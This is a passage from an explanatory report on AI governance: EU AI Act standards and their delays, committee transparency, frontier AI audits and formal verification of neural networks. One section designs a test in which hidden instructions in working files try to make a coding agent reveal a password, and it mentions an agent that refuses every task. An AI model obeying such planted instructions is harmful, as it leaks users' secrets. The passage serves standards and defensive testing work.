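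Their remedy resembles the two layers of Bisconti and Galisai, with general principles above detailed standards for each domain. They add a catalogue of the disturbances relevant to each domain and a repository of test methods that the standards bodies would keep up to date. Providers could propose new methods, which would help a slow procedure keep pace with research. But providers also have an interest in proposing tests that their products pass, so someone else would need to screen the proposals. The criticism dates from 2025 and concerns drafts and plans, so the finished standards may be more specific.

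### Writing a robustness clause

The coding agent shows how much a committee has to decide. An attacker can hide instructions in a file, telling any AI agent that reads it to reveal a password. "The system shall be robust" could become this clause:

> The laboratory shall give the agent 1,000 different coding tasks, each with a password in the working files and hidden instructions to reveal it. The agent shall complete at least 800 tasks. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the leak rate shall be below 1%.

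The metric is the leak rate, the share of tasks in which the agent reveals the password. The disturbance is the hidden instructions. The pass mark is a leak rate of 1%. The upper end of the confidence interval must stay within that limit, so the rate measured in the test has to be somewhat lower. With 1,000 tasks, the agent can leak at most four times, which gives an upper end of about 0.9%. Five leaks give slightly more than 1%.

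The interval makes a large difference. If the clause required only that the observed rate be below 1%, an agent could leak nine times and pass, and one with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass about 46% of the time. Under the clause as written, that agent would pass about 3% of the time. However, the stricter clause would also fail a good agent, with a true rate of 0.3%, about 18% of the time. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake, but testing would cost more.

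The word "different" also matters. If the laboratory made the 1,000 tasks by rewording each of 40 originals 25 times, and the correlation within each family were 0.1, the correction for related prompts would leave the equivalent of about 294 independent tasks. The agent could then leak nothing and still narrowly fail to meet the 1% limit.

Some of these choices are technical. Once the committee has fixed the limit and the risk of error it will accept, a statistician can calculate the sample size. Security researchers can find out which hidden instructions attackers use. But several decisions are value judgements:

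- **What counts as failure.** The clause counts leaked passwords and ignores deleted files. It also treats the password to a hobby website and the password to a bank as equally important.
- **Which attackers the agent must withstand.** Research can show what a skilled attacker would try, but not whether a product for small businesses has to resist one.
- **Who bears the risk of error.** A confidence level of 95% favours customers over the makers of good agents. A level of 80% would shift some of the risk back to customers.
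- **How many leaks are tolerable.** At 1%, an agent that met 10,000 such attacks a year could leak up to 100 passwords. A hospital might insist on 0.1%, which would take about ten times as many tests.
- **How much usefulness to demand.** An agent that refused every task would never leak. The requirement to complete 800 tasks prevents this, but no experiment can show that 800 is better than 700.

The clause also sets an absolute limit, while many definitions of robustness compare performance with and without the disturbance. Under a purely relative definition, an agent that leaked 20% of passwords both with and without hidden instructions would count as perfectly robust.

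### A self-certified emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to carry out a full certification of a real system themselves. The system recognises emotions in faces, a use that the AI Act classes as high-risk. It is part of an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer and the story on the screen changes with the viewer's expression. As no harmonised standard was available, they used the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on six aspects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

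They examined only reliability and fairness, both of which they rated as medium risks for this use. They didn't have time to examine other aspects with the same rating. The original software was no longer under development, so they rebuilt its model as a starting point, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across four emotions (minimum 60%) | 53.88% | 68.19% |
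| Average confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Labels for age, race and gender | None at first | Added |

The earlier documentation reported accuracy but not the low confidence. A model that guessed blindly among four emotions would give each a probability of 25%, and the original model's confidence was barely above that even when it was right. Autischer and colleagues conclude that a review of documents alone can miss a serious fault, and that the catalogue's questions led them to better data and a better model.

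The paper treats the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but confidence is useful only if it matches accuracy. If 78.7% is the average over all test images, the improved model is overconfident by about ten points, whereas the original was underconfident. The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret because the improved model's data included an additional collection of faces, so the two scores may not come from equally difficult images.

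The fairness assessment depended heavily on the assessors' judgment. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points. Autischer and colleagues judged both gaps acceptable. But accuracy was only 45.61% for people over 70, and more than 68% for everyone younger. The researchers could not find more training images of older people, and decided that this group was not the installation's main audience. The system satisfied the fairness criteria, and the weakness was recorded as a limitation that would need fixing before other uses. They also accepted a drop in accuracy to 54.89% on blurred images, because whoever runs the installation can control the camera.

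These decisions are reasonable for an art installation, where a mistake changes the plot of a film, but they would be much harder to defend in a hospital. The catalogue left these decisions to the people who built the system. A buyer who saw only that the system had met the criteria for reliability and fairness would not know that it misread most faces over 70. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that an independent assessor would provide additional validation.

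The assessment did not establish whether the system complied with the AI Act. It left four of the catalogue's six aspects unexamined, and the Act also requires a quality management system, monitoring after release and a formal conformity assessment. An organisation must first check that its use of the system is legal, since the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Even top scores on all six aspects would not have given the developers a presumption of conformity, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

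## Who writes and enforces AI standards, and why they arrive late

Autischer and colleagues assessed their system with a research organisation's questionnaire because no harmonised standard existed. The European Commission had asked for a full set of standards by April 2025. By late October 2026 it had only one, on quality management, and the EU had postponed the legal duties that the other standards would support. The delay leaves companies and auditors without agreed criteria. It has also drawn attention to the committee that drafts the standards, because the public cannot find out who employs its members.

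### The European timetable

The dates below come mainly from a European Parliament timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, and from a Council of the EU working paper.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
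| June 2025 | The Commission issues a revised request, after the committee misses the deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce emergency measures to speed up the work |
| July 2026 | An amendment to the Act takes effect and postpones the duties for high-risk systems; CEN and CENELEC announce the first finished standard |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal |
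| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

Some delay was likely from the start. The Commission sent its request while the AI Act was still a proposal, and the final text left the committee only nine months to match its drafts to the law. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission says it examined that standard and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, because the standard and the Act differ in how they understand risk and in their overall objective. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together,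 and their structure and scope.

The Council paper gives the deadline in the revised request as August 2026, while the Parliament's timeline gives August 2025. The committee missed both dates. The later one is more plausible, since the earlier one would have allowed about two months.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that, under the emergency measures, a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this measure exceptional and temporary. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, adds that a new calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments. Without the formal vote, the committee can publish a standard even if someone found a serious gap in it during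 the enquiry. The Commission could still refuse to cite such a standard, and a member state or the European Parliament could object after citation.

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies more time. Its recitals cite the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But legislators set fixed dates that do not depend on the standards, so the duties will begin even if the committee is late again.

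Some drafts already leave providers little time before their duties start. The committee submitted the draft standard on logging to the enquiry in May 2026, more than 15 months after that stage was due, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*. The entry lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. The Commission took at least eleven weeks to cite the first standard after its publication. If it takes eleven weeks again, providers will have less than four months between when the logging standard is cited and when their duties start.

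### The first standard with legal effect

The finished standard is EN 18286:2026, which specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The presumption does not cover the Act's other requirements.

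EN 18286 gives companies a common framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but compliance with it, as with ISO/IEC 42001, shows little about any particular product. The standard for robustness does not exist yet.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in the request: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts in progress on several of these. It also lists a finished standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, a subject outside the ten areas.

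The Commission can usually ask outside consultants to check a standard before citing it, but it chose to use its own staff for the AI Act. They work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits the last criterion awkwardly because a quality management system is a property of a company, but the Act itself requires providers to have one. The checklist also gives the Commission good grounds to refuse standards on robustness and accuracy that are as vague as the texts Tamponi and colleagues criticised.

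### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Experts join their AI committee, JTC 21, through one of those bodies. EU law also gives a special role to four European associations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. All four follow the committee's work. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer association, has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental association mostly monitors the committee's work.

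Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 other organisations with partner or liaison status. They can comment on drafts, but the national bodies hold the formal vote.

The Commission holds no official statistics on how many of the experts work for AI companies, and two partial counts give different impressions. The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 23 academics (16%) and 13 civil society representatives (9%) in a sample of members, according to an unsigned web article, *Big tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. Those percentages imply a sample of about 144 people,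 three-quarters of whom came from neither group.

Both counts could be accurate. The questionnaire's total includes public authorities and "independents". An independent consultant may have technology companies as clients, so Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. The questionnaire results are behind a personal login, so outsiders cannot check how many members answered or how they described themselves.

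Participants also differ in how much time they can spend on standards, which a headcount does not measure. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. The EU gives the four associations grants totalling about €4.2 million a year, from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses, but this money covers standards in every field. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of the associations' costs, but acknowledges that they still struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

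### Access to drafts and finished texts

CEN and CENELEC do not release their working documents to outsiders, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about attendees' identities and employers. Outsiders can read and comment on a draft at the enquiry stage, but they cannot find out who proposed a clause or which alternatives the committee rejected.

Suppose an early draft of the robustness standard set a maximum leak rate of 1%, and the enquiry draft let the provider choose the limit. The change might reflect a sound technical objection, or the interests of companies whose products would have failed. A reader could not tell which without the minutes and the members' affiliations.

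Standards bodies also charge for their texts. DIN (2026), the German body, sells its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. A separate DIN (2026) catalogue page gives a starting price of €173.40 for the draft on risk management, which was open for German comments until 11 November 2026. These are small sums for a developer, but ten standards at about €150 each would be more noticeable for a charity or a university researcher, especially if the committee revises them often.

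In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had requested from the Commission (case C-588/21 P). The court reasoned that the standards have legal effects and form part of EU law.

The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after citing them in the Official Journal. It argues that a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing drafts, minutes or experts' contributions would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished texts through their members. On this reading, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026, and the Commission should give it to anyone who asks. But the ruling would not help anyone who wants to influence a standard, because it would apply only once the text was final.

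### The Ombudsman's request

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry summarises the group's main concerns as undisclosed members and interests, unpublished minutes, and a process in which large technology companies prevail. The group also asked for rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

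The main question in the inquiry, which began in September 2025, was how much responsibility the Commission has for a private committee's work. In James Elliott Construction, a 2016 case about building materials, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. The Commission replied that it does so. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, and it reviews each standard before citing it. But it regards technical content as a matter for the standards organisations, and their structure and procedures as internal affairs. It also said it could not disclose who employs the experts because it did not know. The committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

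On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request covers what the Commission should ensure that the standards organisations do, so it challenges the Commission's position that their procedures are a matter for the organisations themselves. She cannot force the Commission to comply. The Commission does have ways to persuade the organisations, because it pays for some of their work and decides whether their standards gain legal effect.

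### The case for industry experts

The Commission defends the committee mainly on the grounds of expertise. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how AI systems work, and many of these people work for the companies that build the systems. A rule against conflicts of interest would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and the Commission values a text that reflects consensus.

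Consensus also has a practical advantage, because engineers who have built similar systems can spot an unworkable test before it becomes the norm. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so providers could avoid a test they considered unworkable.

This is a good argument for including industry experts on committees, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret, since a committee can publish affiliations without excluding anyone. Expertise also does not settle the value judgements in a standard, such as how many leaks customers should tolerate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly objected while the Act was still under negotiation that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. It described its evidence as inconclusive, because little information about the process was public.

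*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC, proposes amending the EU's regulation on standardisation to define each party's role more clearly and strengthen civil society's participation. A faster option for AI is for the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which Article 41 of the AI Act allows. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards did not meet the Act's requirements. If it did write them, officials would be accountable for the value judgements, but they would still need technical advice from the same small pool of experts.

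### What covers frontier models

The ten requested areas concern high-risk AI systems. Frontier models fall under a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose AI, and the Commission had not requested standards for it by October 2026. The duties for these models have nevertheless applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The EU kept these duties in place even though nobody had begun to write the standards, while it postponed the duties for hiring tools because their standards were late.

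The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of this gap. The Commission has endorsed it as a way for providers to comply, but unlike a harmonised standard, it does not create a presumption of conformity.

The code's requirements can be hard to apply. Commitment 8, for example, covers who manages systemic risk within a company. A provider must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these measures by their wording, context and purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because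 they most need clarification, and offers a detailed checklist.

An auditor could probably use that checklist to tell whether a company has assigned each responsibility. "Appropriate" resources are harder to check. If a developer gives its risk team five people and 1% of its computing power, the auditor can verify both figures but has no required minimum to compare them with. Culture is even harder to assess, though interviews and records of past disagreements would provide some evidence.

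Companies' own safety frameworks are the other main source of criteria. The code builds on them, since it requires a provider to describe how it allocates responsibilities in a Safety and Security Framework.

| | Harmonised standard | Code of Practice | Company's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | First citation came 41 months after the request | The Commission endorsed it before the first AI standard appeared | The company can revise it whenever it likes |
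| Who approves it | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The Commission | The company |
| Precision | The Commission checks that clauses leave no room for arbitrary choices | Some measures need a legal commentary | As precise as the company chooses |
| Effect under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity | Helps to show compliance, without a presumption | None on its own |

Speed matters more for frontier models than for lifts or toys, because a standard that took 41 months to write would describe tests for models that developers had long since replaced. But a company that can revise its framework in a week can also weaken it that quickly, perhaps just before releasing a model that would have broken the old rules. An auditor could guard against this by checking each release against the version of the framework in force when the company began testing the model, and by reporting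 any later change.

### What an auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and compare developers' systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including its information security and internal use of AI.

An auditor first needs criteria, which Brundage and colleagues say can come from the company's stated policies, the regulations that apply to it and the industry's best practices. The company's policies are the easiest to use but the weakest, because a developer that promises little will pass easily. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, so that they do more than confirm the tests the company selected. Letting auditors choose makes an audit harder to game, but also harder to compare with other audits.

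Second, auditors need access. Depending on the claim, they may have to inspect the inside of a model, the training process, the use of computing power and the records of decisions, and to interview staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents too sensitive to share, but the auditor would have to trust the summary and would need to know who had chosen and instructed the system.

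Few organisations have all the expertise that audits require in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, so auditors could subcontract or form consortia. To protect their independence, they would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period when moving to or from a developer. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

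An audit also goes out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. A finding about the coding agent might hold only while the company uses the same model, list of approved addresses and monitoring software. Automated checks could watch for such changes. Things that change more slowly, such as governance, would need a full assessment only occasionally.

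### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers distinguish between audits that reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. The levels measure how confident a reader can be in the auditor's findings, whether those findings are favourable or damning.

At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the starting point for frontier AI in general. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, where the auditor sees more unpublished information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the organisation. METR's early reviews of Anthropic seem closer to AAL-1, because METR had to trust the company on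 several important points.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 require the auditor to take even less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would change the conclusion. For example, a developer might say it has trained no model more capable than the one under audit. The auditor could not rely on interviews and company records to confirm this, because a dishonest company could prepare both, and would need an independent way to account for all of the company's computing power. Neither level is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials to develop them.

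Someone would need to police labels such as AAL-2, or auditors could award themselves higher levels than their work deserved. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They base the proposal on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards.

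Developers would also need a reason to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require them from companies that sell AI to the public sector, with stricter requirements for health and defence. They also want governments to settle whether insurance covers harm from AI, since insurers that must pay for such harm would want to know how well a developer controls it. These incentives would most influence companies that need public contracts or affordable insurance. They would do less to restrain a developer that used a dangerous model only internally, unless its contracts or insurance covered internal use.

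For now, the criteria an auditor can use depend on the product. An auditor can assess the quality management system of a high-risk AI provider in the EU against EN 18286, and if the provider passes, the authorities must presume that it meets Article 17. An auditor assessing a frontier model can use the Code of Practice and the developer's own framework, but would have to decide what "appropriate" means and defend that decision if the developer disagreed.

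## Proving properties of neural networks

Auditors can reasonably disagree about whether a developer's resources are "appropriate". A mathematical proof leaves no room for such disagreement once people agree on the exact statement to prove. Engineers have used proofs for decades to check chip designs and safety-critical software, and researchers have extended the methods to neural networks. They can now prove some properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They cannot do the same for a frontier language model, partly because of its size and partly because nobody has defined "harmful" or "honest" precisely enough for a proof.

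### System, environment and specification

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system (*S*), a model of its environment (*E*) and a specification (Φ) of the property to prove. A program called a verifier then tries to establish whether *S* satisfies Φ when operating in *E*. If the answer is no, the verifier normally gives a counter-example, a specific case in which the system violates Φ. If the answer is yes, some verifiers also give a certificate of the proof.

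For a neural network, *S* consists of its parameters and the arrangement of its layers, *E* can be a range of inputs, and Φ is a condition on the outputs. A proof covers every input in the range, including untested ones, but none outside it. A verifier can also run out of time before it proves or disproves that the condition holds.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes:

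- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The two middle values come from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common building block of neural networks. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The specification is that *y* never exceeds 1.

The quickest method calculates the range of possible values at each step through the network. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does *h*₂. Adding the two ranges gives *y* ≤ 2. These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because they don't account for the connection between *h*₁ and *h*₂. *h*₁ equals 1 only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and *h*₂ equals 1 only when those values are swapped, so both can't equal 1 at once.

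Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, then *h*₁ is 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. This proves the specification. If the specification were *y* ≤ 0.9, the inputs *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 would be a counter-example.

Linear bounds are a compromise between the two methods. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. So *h*₁ is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and proves *y* ≤ 1 without splitting. But linear bounds can be too loose to prove other properties. For example, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are never both positive, but when *x*₁ = *x*₂ the bounds allow both to be 0.5. Splitting on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ proves this property too.

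The best verifiers combine cheap bounds with splitting, in a method called branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds for the whole range of inputs, and stop if they prove Φ.
2. If they don't, choose an undecided unit, meaning one whose input could be either positive or negative, and make a separate case of each.
3. Calculate new bounds for each case, which are usually tighter because the unit is now a simple linear function.
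4. Discard the cases in which the bounds prove Φ, and split the others again.
5. Stop when no cases remain or when a search finds a counter-example.

Each split can double the number of cases, so *n* undecided units can require up to 2*ⁿ* cases. Ten units require at most 1,024, but 300 could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check. In the small network, two undecided units could have required four cases, but the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ settles both. Verifiers for larger networks depend on finding many such ways to reduce the number of cases.

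### Collision avoidance for aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied these ideas to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and later replaced it with 45 neural networks that took up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the distance between the aircraft, their directions and their speeds, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

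Engineers had certified earlier versions of the system partly by simulating 1.5 million encounters. If that many independent encounters produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 2 in a million, but only for encounters like those simulated. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out bad advice over whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds.

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, looks for an input that violates the property being checked. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily break the ReLU's rule, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. They often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to settle the rest.

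They checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. The table lists seven, and Reluplex proved each of the other three on a single network.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counter-examples for 35 | 23 hours |
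| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | |
| If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was a weak left turn, the new advice is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counter-example | 11 hours |

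The last counter-example exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. But they decided that the 35 networks that violated the second property were behaving acceptably. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The counter-examples showed that this specification was too strict. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice, because the verifier can prove it without producing a counter-example.

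All ten properties are about the advice, not about whether the aircraft will collide. To prove that they will not collide, a verifier would also need a model of how both aircraft move after the advice. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work on which situations are safe.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could alter the network's advice. A network is locally robust around an input *x* if it gives the same answer whenever each component of *x* changes by at most δ. For one input, Reluplex proved this in six seconds for δ = 0.01 but needed about four hours for δ = 0.1. A larger range usually leaves more units undecided. Proving robustness for all inputs at once was harder because the verifier has to compare two copies of the network, and they managed it only for small networks.

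Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The result concerns the worst case, so a verifier can still be fast on many real networks, but success on one network doesn't guarantee that it will finish on another in a reasonable time.

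### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counter-example earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counter-examples.

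The competition includes all ten ACAS Xu properties, which make 186 problems across the 45 networks. Three verifiers solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the cases on which Reluplex had run out of time. Faster hardware and better methods both helped. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple, which calculates linear bounds and never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 problems in which the property holds.

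The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counter-examples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying small images into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
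| Generating images of a vehicle ahead and checking its distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators include the largest networks in the table, but they have only five inputs, and each problem confines these to small ranges. The largest network in the whole competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and a proof that covers changes to one pixel guarantees much less than one that covers changes to the whole image.

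The 94% also depends on the choice of problems. Participants and other researchers propose them, and the participants vote on which to include in the main track. On a new set of 60 problems, chosen partly because earlier runs had been slow or unsuccessful, α,β-CROWN solved only 38. These problems use image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs easier. One of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classifies only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Such changes are barely visible, so the guarantees are narrow despite the loss of accuracy.

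A verifier can also be wrong, since it may have bugs. The competition's organisers include some problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counter-examples. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer or missing counter-example, another leading verifier had 94, and five had none. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If a verifier wrongly claims to have proved a property and no competitor finds a counter-example, the mistake goes unnoticed. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require certificates that others can check. Users would then not have to trust the verifier or whoever wrote it. Certificates would be useful for Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

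Rounding is another problem, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round the results of their calculations. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex could not guarantee correct answers for this reason. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counter-examples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so one verifier could score for proving a property and another for "disproving" it. The 2026 rules accept such a counter-example only if its inputs meet the specification exactly and its outputs miss by no more than 0.0001. It earns full points but does not count against a verifier that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline results may still depend on the software that runs the network. A developer who publishes a proof should therefore identify both that software and the model version.

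### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the explosion of cases because it uses only the network's outputs. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the most common answer if that answer has a large enough lead.

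Suppose the noise added to each component follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and *p*B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and is unrelated to the specification Φ. The formula comes from the worst possible classifier, for which moving the input by a distance *r* lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*A) by *r*/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(*p*B) by the same amount. The gap between them shrinks by 2*r*/σ and reaches zero when *r* = *R*.

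With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the two inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so *R* is about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a small colour image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, every value can therefore change by about 5 steps out of 255, or a few values can change by much more, within this radius.

The formula is a mathematical theorem, but the guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large network. The user has to estimate it from a sample. If the classifier gives the same answer for 299 noisy copies in a row, the user can be 95% confident that *p*A is at least 0.99, by the same calculation as for a safety test with no failures. A procedure with 95% confidence can produce a false guarantee up to 5% of the time. Testing more copies would reduce that risk. To double the radius *R* at the same confidence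 level without changing σ, the user would need about 1.8 million copies with the same answer. More noise would also increase the radius, but it would make the images harder to recognise.

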